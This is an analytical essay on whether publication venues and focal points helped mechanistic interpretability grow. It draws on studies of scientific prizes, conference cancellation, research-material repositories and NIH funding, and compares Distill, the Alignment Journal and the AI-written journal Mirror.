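An event study compares two groups before and after a dated event that affected only one of them. The event's effect is hard to isolate if something else relevant happened around the same time. Nanda posted his list within weeks of the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew a lot of attention to language models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* came out within weeks of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The best date to study is probably 22 December 2021, when Anthropic published the first paper on its thread, because it leaves 11 months of data before ChatGPT's release.

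The outcome should be the number of people who publish or post on a subject for the first time in each quarter, on forums as well as in conferences and preprints. Two readers could sort the work by what it does, whether or not its author calls it mechanistic. The main comparison group would be newcomers to NLP interpretability, who could use the same language models, including the open GPT-2, though many of them didn't know about the forums where people discussed the thread. Newcomers to other AI safety topics on the Alignment Forum would be a second, because the same philanthropists funded them. Leaving out company employees would reduce the effect of hiring.

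For the comparison with NLP interpretability, let N_gt be the number of newcomers to group g in quarter t, and let T_g be 1 for the mechanistic group and 0 for the other. The researcher would estimate

log N_gt = α_g + λ_t + Σ_k β_k T_g 1[t = t₀ + k] + e_gt.

Here α_g allows the groups to differ in size, λ_t captures whatever affects both groups in a quarter, t₀ is the quarter of the release and e_gt is the error. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when quarter t is k quarters from the release and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the last quarter before the release, so each β_k is the gap between the groups k quarters from the release, minus the gap in that omitted quarter.

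In an invented example, newcomers to mechanistic work rise from 12 to 30 a quarter, while newcomers to NLP interpretability rise from 40 to 60. The 50% growth in NLP interpretability suggests that mechanistic newcomers would have risen to 18 anyway. The estimated effect is therefore log(30/18) = 0.51, or 67% more newcomers than expected.

Even an effect that large would be hard to detect. If newcomers arrive independently, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 24% fall to a 264% increase. With four such quarters on each side of the release, the interval narrows to an increase of 13% to 146%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because friends and classmates often take up a subject together.

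| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both interpretability groups grow at the same rate after the release | They grew for a shared reason, such as stronger models, and the thread added little |
| The mechanistic group starts to pull ahead before the release | The thread followed the growth |
| The mechanistic group gains newcomers and NLP interpretability loses about as many | The thread changed what newcomers worked on without attracting more of them |
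| Mechanistic work and other AI safety topics both pull ahead of NLP interpretability | Grants or growing worry about AI are a better explanation |
| The mechanistic group pulls ahead of both comparison groups soon after the release, and neither shrinks | The thread probably brought people in |

The first four results would count against the claim that the thread made the field grow, if the intervals were narrow enough to rule out a large effect. The comparison would probably understate the thread's influence, because some NLP researchers read its work on induction heads with excitement. The thread may also have influenced people who read it in 2022 and published after ChatGPT came out, and this design would miss them.

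Saphra and Wiegreffe think that people who worry about catastrophic AI risk may one day lose interest in interpretability, and that many researchers and some generous funding would leave with them. That would be another, unplanned test of whether focal points cause growth. If the outlets kept running and newcomers kept arriving, the field would have passed its critical mass. If newcomers stopped arriving, the money probably mattered more than the shared reading.

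### Topics after a prize

Studies of other sciences use much better data, though none examines a web journal or a forum. The most relevant studies are of scientific prizes, because they count newcomers to a topic. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in each of the previous ten years, on six measures including papers, citations and new entrants.

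They measured the gap between a prizewinning topic and its matches as

Δ_t = log(Y_t) − log(Ỹ_t),

where Y_t is the prizewinning topic's figure t years after the prize and Ỹ_t is the average for its five matches. For new entrants, Δ was about 0.313 after ten years. Since e^0.313 is about 1.37, prizewinning topics were attracting 37% more newcomers than their matches. They also produced 40% more papers and kept 55% more of their existing researchers. The gap began to open in the year after the prize.

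Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Matching on past growth doesn't rule out that prize committees recognise promising topics before their growth is measurable. Funding does not seem to explain the gap, since grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to prizewinning topics stayed flat after the prize, but Jin and colleagues could check this for only 2,853 topics and one funder. The gap is also an average, and only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

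A prize gives researchers credit and signals to everyone in a discipline that a topic matters, so the study tests two of an outlet's four functions at once. Topics grew more when the prize was for recent work or specific to one discipline, while prize money made a smaller difference. This suggests that the public signal may matter more than the money. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had pointed out that a prize might also discourage researchers if they took it as a sign that the best work on a topic was over, but on average the topics grew.

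The result probably transfers to interpretability only in part. The prizewinning topics already had at least ten years of recorded growth, unlike mechanistic interpretability in 2020. About 46% of the newcomers were rookies whose first publication was on the prizewinning topic, and the rest came from elsewhere in science. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that when a scientist wins a prize, papers by comparable scientists who did not win receive fewer citations than expected. Some of a winning topic's growth may therefore be taken from neighbouring topics.

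### A conference that did not happen

Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start on 30 August. The organisers had already chosen the papers, so the cancellation left a group of papers that had been selected but not presented.

de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, gathered 29,142 papers from this meeting and a similar one in the Midwest, covering 2009 to 2012. For the analysis of citations, they used all of the association's papers and a random fifth of the Midwest papers. They asked how much worse the 2012 papers did than those of earlier years, and subtracted any change at the Midwest meeting, which went ahead. Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. de Leon and McQuillin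 estimate that the cancellation had cost them 5.7 percentage points, so about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had taken place.

After the cancellation, the association posted a printed programme to every participant. Everyone therefore had a list of all the papers, so the missing citations measure what a meeting adds beyond the list. Some of the gain came from improving the work. Less established authors seem to have benefited mainly because presenting a paper and hearing comments helped them finish it. There were signs that people who shared a session with better-known authors went on to cite them.

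In related work on the same cancellation, de Leon, McQuillin and colleagues found that participants did not write fewer papers afterward, after adjusting for quality, but were 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. Their new collaborations also tended to stay within existing cliques. A single meeting thus affected who noticed whom and who worked together, but did not measurably change how much research people did.

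These results bear on the help and common knowledge an outlet can provide, and they are stronger evidence for meetings than for lists or websites. They may also matter for the split between mechanistic and NLP researchers, since meetings seem to loosen cliques. But they are weak evidence about growth, because political science already had thousands of employed academics and an annual meeting to return to in 2013, and de Leon and McQuillin measured attention to papers rather than the arrival of new people. Some of their estimates also lost statistical significance when they compared only closely matched papers, although the estimates regained it once they accounted for differences between authors.

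### Moving research materials to a public collection

Biologists who want to build on an experiment often need the cells that the original team used. They can ask that team, which may be slow or unwilling to help, or order from a biological resource centre, which tests cells, stores them and sells them to anyone. The testing matters because many laboratories unknowingly worked for years with samples contaminated by HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells.

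In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) tested whether these centres make research more influential or just collect materials from research that would have been influential anyway. Articles whose materials ended up at the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, received over 220% more citations than similar articles in the same journals. The centre may not have caused all of that difference, since some of its materials may have come from research that was already influential.

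Furman and Stern therefore looked at three collections that had moved to the centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs because of funding problems, and the third moved when the scientist who ran it left the National Cancer Institute. Furman and Stern compared 108 articles linked to these collections with 108 similar ones. They estimated that moving the materials raised citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The effect is large, but selection still accounts for much of the raw difference.

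MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports increases of 116% for articles in less prestigious journals and 70% for those in leading journals. It suggests that researchers had more reason to doubt findings from lesser-known sources until they could test the materials themselves. Furman and Stern also roughly calculated that such centres lower the cost of each additional citation by a factor of ten.

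This is the best evidence that making work easier to start has an effect, and interpretability has close equivalents to the resource centres. Nanda's TransformerLens, the trained autoencoders of Gemma Scope and the tools on Neuronpedia all give people materials they would otherwise have to make. But a shared library of code may save researchers less, because anyone can copy software almost for free, while cells need freezers, shipping and regular tests. Nobody checks interpretability tools the way a resource centre checks cells. Furman and Stern's method also deals well with selection among existing articles, but more citations to an article need not mean that more people joined the field.

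### The price of changing direction

A funder could try paying researchers to change topics if focal points did not steer them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much this would cost, using NIH competitions that set aside money for a particular topic. The estimate is based on whether each scientist applied, how close the topic was to their earlier work, and how much money was offered.

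Whether scientists applied to a competition depended far more on how close its topic was to their own work than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a competition's topic had roughly 100 times the effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Most scientists ignored money for topics far from their own.

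*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an account for a general audience, estimates that a 30% change in direction takes about $4 million in expected funding. The competitions Myers studied offered only $2 million to $3 million in total across all winners. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered qualitatively small, would take an extra $1 million a year. The two figures measure change differently, so they cannot confirm each other, but both are far more than a small field's funders could offer many people.

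Myers also checked whether the grants worked by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the agency had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, and in the published paper he thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

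Money is not one of the four functions of an outlet, so this work gives a price to compare with the outlets' effects but does not test them. Sparse autoencoders spread through a large part of the field within months without anyone paying each researcher millions of dollars to adopt them. But most of those researchers were already studying the insides of neural networks, so their move was small and would be cheap on Myers's scale. The high price of moving an established biologist is also a poor guide to moving a student, who has no laboratory or specialism to give up. People who run outlets and want a field to grow would do best to recruit researchers early in their careers, as Nanda's list and MATS tried to do.

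The MATS training programme could use Myers's method to measure its own effect. It could follow applicants it narrowly accepted or rejected and compare how many in each group were still working on interpretability five years later. This would show how the programme affects people who already want to join, but it would not explain why they applied.

### Hilbert's problems

David Hilbert, a German mathematician, presented ten unsolved problems at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in August 1900 and published a list of 23. Max Dehn, his former student, solved the third within the year by showing that two triangular pyramids of equal volume cannot always be cut into matching pieces. The tenth problem was to find a general method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists, completing earlier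 work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Mathematicians became known for solving one of Hilbert's problems, so the list offered them recognition as well as questions to work on.

It is much less clear that Hilbert's list changed the course of mathematics. Some of its problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, were already famous. Hilbert was also one of the most admired mathematicians alive and supervised many doctoral students at Göttingen, so people would probably have worked on the questions he cared about even without the lecture. Writing for the list's centenary, the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness pointed out that it omitted or barely covered much of mathematics, including applied subjects. Hilbert spent much of the next decade on integral equations, which had no problem on the list.

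Mathematics grew enormously in the twentieth century, but so did universities. A version of Jin and colleagues' method could partly separate the effect of Hilbert's list from that of university growth, by comparing his problems with others that were equally well known in 1900 but that he omitted. Without such a comparison, the list's fame is a poor reason to expect much from a new list. Hilbert's readers were also professional mathematicians who would have worked on something anyway. His list might be evidence that lists influence what a field works on, but it is almost no evidence on whether they make the field grow.

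### When popularity slows discovery

A research topic can grow without the field making more progress. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising problems at random, about 63 of the problems will get at least one researcher. If a famous article leads half of the researchers to pick from ten of the problems, and the rest pick from the other 90, only about 48 will. The ten favoured problems get five researchers each on average, while more than half of the others get none. The repetition is useful if a problem needs several attempts or if earlier results need checking, and wasteful otherwise.

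Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, used millions of biomedical papers and patents spanning 30 years to infer how scientists choose which relationships between chemicals to investigate next. They treated chemicals as points in a network and each published relationship between two of them as a link. Scientists tended to add to what was known about molecules that were already important, and they became more cautious over time.

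Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The usual strategy worked well at first, when almost everything around the important molecules was unknown. It became inefficient in a mature field, where riskier choices would have found new links much faster. The usual strategy suited individual scientists, who need to publish steadily. The simulations treat each new link as a discovery and value all links about equally, so they cannot measure the value of understanding one important thing thoroughly.

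The same focal point could therefore help a field when it is young and slow it down later. In 2020, the handful of people doing mechanistic work lost little by all studying InceptionV1, and they could check one another's results. Six new sparse autoencoder designs in about three months look more like the later stage, when many people add to a popular subject and few look elsewhere.

Rzhetsky and colleagues also concluded that science would move faster if people published their failures. For example, someone who chose a problem from Nanda's list could rarely learn from the people who had already given up on it. An outlet that made reports of failure worth writing might speed up discovery even if it attracted no new researchers.

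## New venues built on purpose in 2026

The Alignment Journal would publish some of those reports of failure. Its scope includes refutations of published results, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, planned it from scratch and explained their decisions in a series of posts, so it is a good test of whether anyone can design an anchor outlet, a publication that most people in a field read and expect their colleagues to have read. Mirror, an interpretability journal written entirely by language models, is a second test with nearly the opposite design.

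### Scarce reviewers

The Alignment Journal's founders think that expert attention is scarce and that existing venues waste it. Traditional journals are slow, and the people who run them often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term capability gains and rely on rushed reviewers, and workshops give authors no formal publication. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get deep criticism, and universities don't reward the experts who write it.

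The LessWrong team had reasoned differently when it founded the Alignment Forum. The team wrote that it might have built a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but that it now expected a forum to provide faster review (quoted by Pablo, 2022, in the EA Forum's encyclopedia). The history of the logit lens supports both views, since commenters soon improved the post but it took more than two years for anyone to establish where the method failed.

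The journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers. The founders' provisional scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who writes a public summary of the review gets another $300. Suppose three people review a 20-page paper. Two write standard reviews within three weeks and earn $600 each. The third writes an excellent review within two weeks, adds a public summary, and earns $1,500. The total is $2,700, close to the $3,000 average per paper that the founders consider reasonable.

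The founders had tried a cheaper version, at about $850 a paper, at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The trial is weak evidence that paying reviewers works, because the founders could not separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline and had not yet paid anyone when they described it.

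The journal's founders also listed several ways that paying reviewers could go wrong. Outsiders might think researchers were pocketing philanthropic money, editors might pay their friends more, and some government employees and foreign students may not be allowed to accept payment. The journal plans to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a weaker incentive.

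Each accepted paper comes with its abstract and a reviewer's summary, which covers the paper's weaknesses, earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. At ODYSSEY, one paper proved conditions under which very wide, randomly initialised networks behave like random functions. It proposed such networks as a test case for a conjecture that, roughly, any very unlikely property of a network has a short explanation. The reviewer described the mathematics as useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", and explained what the conjecture would require of mechanistic interpretability, which a newcomer couldn't have learned from the abstract.

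Authors don't have to endorse the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it. Reviewers are anonymous during review, but the Alignment Journal publishes their names by default when it accepts the paper. Distill made its whole review discussion public. The Alignment Journal's founders think public discussion makes people more defensive and that readers don't want to follow an argument through several rounds.

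The journal accepts and publishes papers year-round. The founders want to format them for the web but decided against interactive diagrams, because they expected only a modest benefit for a lot of effort. They said they had learned from Distill's post-mortem and were prepared to launch with plain PDFs. They also plan to give the journal a serial number and DOIs, as Distill had, although Distill's editors eventually doubted that journal status had won their authors much credit.

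### The board, the money and a rule about interpretability

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers can hear complaints about the senior and managing editors. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated a standard method of training language models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Daniel Murfet, a senior editor, studies how structure develops inside networks during training, which is close to mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda are not on either board.

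The Alignment Journal got its first year of funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, gave in-kind support. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs a research fellowship, houses the journal until it can become independent.

The editors want each paper to make a claim that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They therefore decline without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

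This would exclude much of the field's past work. A paper showing that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors would fail. *Zoom In* made three claims about networks in general, but Olah and colleagues deliberately stated them more strongly than their evidence allowed, and the journal requires claims to be "worthy of belief". The mathematical account of why the Jacobian lens favours certain directions would have a better chance than the paper that introduced the lens.

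The rule makes sense after the rush to new sparse autoencoder designs. The editors also write that a better benchmark score doesn't by itself show insight. But young fields need catalogues and replications as well as theorems, and under this rule those have to go to other outlets. The Alignment Journal could become the main outlet for alignment theory without doing much to coordinate mechanistic interpretability.

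### The first weeks of open submissions

On 22 October 2026, the Alignment Journal announced that it was open for submissions. Around the day of the announcement, the Alignment Journal's front page listed four papers under review and no published ones:

- One asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions, even if no reviewer on it is trustworthy alone.
- One models how optimising hard for an imperfect version of human values can end in catastrophe.
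- One extends a proof that any sufficiently general and capable agent must contain a model of its environment.
- One reviews the weaknesses of 23 proposed ways to control a superintelligent AI, including interpretability.

None of the four papers is mainly about the internals of trained networks. The site shows how many reviewers each paper has, and any researcher can volunteer. Only three of the nine reviewer places were filled, two of them on the paper reviewing control methods. The journal had just opened when these figures were recorded, and its editors also recruit reviewers themselves.

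The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) opened to submissions all year round a week later, on 29 October. Its editors gave similar reasons, including that a single deadline leads them to assign reviewers by availability instead of expertise. But this journal already published the papers of an annual conference with hundreds of submissions, and it expects authors to present accepted papers at the next one. It was changing the schedule of an existing community, whereas the Alignment Journal has to bring together people from fields as far apart as decision theory and statistical physics. The Alignment Journal's sister project, ILIAD, does have a community, but a smaller and more mathematical one.

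### Mirror and automated papers

Mirror welcomes much of the work that the Alignment Journal declines. According to the statement of aims in The Living Library's *Mirror*, the Machine Institute publishes the journal, and language models plan, carry out and write all of its research, which is about language models. The institute worries that AI companies are automating work on more powerful systems faster than anyone is automating research into understanding them.

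The institute also expects later models to be trained on Mirror's articles, and it thinks those models can use large numbers of confirmatory findings.

That could help where the field is weak, since people rarely write up replications or failed projects, and a machine doesn't need career credit to do so. But Mirror is unlikely to become an anchor outlet for people, however good its articles are. It is meant to publish more than anyone will read, so readers can't expect others to have seen the same articles.

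The statement calls for rigorous research but doesn't explain who or what checks it. The open-source *AutoInterp Agent Framework* shows how the process could work, although its documentation doesn't mention Mirror, whose methods may differ. The program picks three related papers from a collection of 563, which includes some from Distill and Anthropic's thread, and a language model reads them and proposes questions. Another step chooses one question based on feasibility, importance and relevance. An AI agent then plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and judges whether the results answer the question, repeating this for up to six rounds by default. Other agents draw the figures and write the report.

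Finally, an agent reviews the report and gives a verdict of reject, revise or accept. If it asks for revisions, it writes separate recommendations that go back to the agent doing the experiments. If it rejects the report, the program adds "REJECT" to the name of the project's folder. The program skips the review if the reviewing agent cannot run. A full run takes about two hours and needs no human feedback, though a user can turn on pauses to give some.

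This machine reviewer is far less independent than a human one. It may be the same model that wrote the paper, in which case it probably has the same blind spots. The questions also come from existing papers, so the program is likely to extend what the field already studies, an approach Rzhetsky and colleagues found inefficient in mature fields.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field a dream problem for research agents because the experiments run on a computer and researchers can test causal claims directly. He argues that the difficulty has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. His system, still in progress, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalise. Rerunning experiments would catch errors that a reviewer who only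 reads the report might miss.

It is hard to tell how researchers have received Mirror. Under one of the Alignment Journal's posts, a commenter writing on behalf of the journal's team asked whether anyone got value from Mirror, describing it as a "fully automated journal".

### When papers cost less to write than to check

A computer running AutoInterp continuously would produce 12 reports a day, or about 4,400 a year. Paying human reviewers $3,000 per report would cost about $13 million a year. The program's own reviewer would reject some reports, but few people would accept its verdict as certification.

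The informal channels are poorly equipped for this. LessWrong's voters, the Alignment Forum's small membership and arXiv's moderators had an easier job when a long technical article took weeks to write, because the effort was some evidence of care. The Alignment Journal also depends on these channels, since it requires authors to post a preprint on arXiv or a similar site before submitting.

The journal does not plan to ban machine assistance. Its founders doubt they could enforce a ban, and they want authors and reviewers to use the best tools available while remaining responsible for their work. Riedel expects the editors to reject low-quality submissions by hand at first, so that reviewers seldom have to read them. It is unclear how soon the editors will need automated help.

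The founders are working on a tool that points out errors an editor can check quickly. If it proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors before an editor reads them. The authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticisms and fixed any real problems. If software detected machine-written text, editors would only look more closely, because the founders think such text is often poor but don't want to reject it for that reason alone.

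The Alignment Journal's survey of automated reviewing describes a large trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one machine-written review for less than a dollar. Survey participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But 49.4% said the machine reviews missed things a person would have caught, and only 13.8% said the reviews changed their evaluation. They were weakest at judging novelty and importance. Mirror can partly avoid this weakness because it welcomes incremental results, but the Alignment Journal cannot because it asks for papers that are the most valuable thing for at least some researchers to read now.

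### Comparison with Distill

| | Distill | Alignment Journal | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per article | 20 to 80 hours of editing in the early years, by volunteers | Paid reviews, with unpaid editors and staff who handle formatting | Machine time |
| Incentives | Credit for unusually clear explanations | Pay and public credit for reviewers, an archival publication for authors | No human author to reward |
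| Independence | Editors wrote many of the articles; reviews were public | A board separate from the managing editors; reviews confidential, summaries public | No checking procedure in its statement of aims |
| Starting audience | Machine learning researchers, many of whom already knew the editors' work | LessWrong readers, people from ILIAD and the board's academic colleagues | People and future AI systems |

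The Alignment Journal tries to avoid the work that most exhausted Distill's editors. Its own editors organise the review, paid reviewers do the detailed reading, and nobody redraws the authors' diagrams. The journal also gives up what made Distill's articles distinctive, so it has to attract readers with its results and reviews alone. Its founders had not yet settled a policy on conflicts of interest when they published their plans, and such conflicts are likely in a small field where editors, authors and reviewers know one another.

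### The yearly cost of intensive editing

An outlet could combine Distill's editing with paid staff and paid reviewers. Suppose it receives 60 submissions a year, declines 36 after a quick look, sends 24 to reviewers and publishes 12. Its yearly cost is

C = F + w(2D + 10R + eP) + rR,

where D, R and P are the numbers of papers declined, reviewed and published. Editors spend 2 hours on each paper they decline, 10 hours managing each review and e hours editing each published article. Their time costs w an hour, reviewers receive r for each paper, and F is the fixed cost.

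The middle value of e, 50 hours, comes from Distill's reported range, and r is the Alignment Journal's $3,000. The other figures are assumptions. If an editor costs $180,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, and works 1,800 hours, w is $100 an hour. F is $210,000 a year, made up of $180,000 for one full-time employee to handle software and operations and $30,000 for hosting, accounting and legal work.

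The editors then work 72 + 240 + 600 = 912 hours, about half a full-time job, which costs $91,200. Reviewers receive $72,000. The total is $373,200 a year, or $31,100 per published article.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly cost | Cost per published article |
|---|---|---|
| None | $373,200 | $31,100 |
| 20 hours of editing per article | $337,200 | $28,100 |
| 80 hours of editing per article | $409,200 | $34,100 |
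| Reviewers paid $850 per paper, as at ODYSSEY | $321,600 | $26,800 |
| Half as many papers at every stage | $291,600 | $48,600 |
| Twice as many papers at every stage | $536,400 | $22,350 |

The editing that wore out Distill's volunteers accounts for $60,000 of the total, about a sixth. Fixed costs make up a larger share, so a new outlet with few submissions spends a lot per article. The Alignment Journal has two managing editors and people responsible for software and operations, so its staff could cost more than this estimate assumes. For comparison, its founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

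A funder could afford this, but would still have to find the editors. Distill's post-mortem blamed a shortage of people with both scientific and design skills, and the estimate assumes someone with both will take the job for $180,000. Many such people could earn more at an AI company.

### What a founder controls

The Alignment Journal's founders chose its format, raised the money, set the rules, paid for editorial time and recruited 15 well-known people to its boards. But founding a venue doesn't guarantee striking results. The Circuits thread had its car and curve neurons, and Anthropic's thread had induction heads in its first months, but both teams had done the research themselves and needed somewhere to publish it. The Alignment Journal's founders have to persuade other people to send them work of that quality.

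Well-known editors may help, but researchers can lend a journal their names much more easily than they can give it their best papers. The journal doesn't allow authors to publish the same work elsewhere, so those who submit a paper give up the chance to publish it at a major conference, which universities and companies already recognise. The founders listed this as one disadvantage of their policy.

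An anchor outlet also needs readers with questions in common. Everyone who followed the Circuits thread could examine the same network, but a decision theorist and a statistical physicist may both read the Alignment Journal and care about none of the same papers. The founders plan to give awards to the best papers, partly to create common knowledge about what is worth reading. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew after scientific prizes, which gives some reason for hope, though those topics were already well established. The number of researchers who volunteer to review a stranger's paper may be a better early sign for the journal than the number of submissions, because most volunteers will already care about the paper's question.
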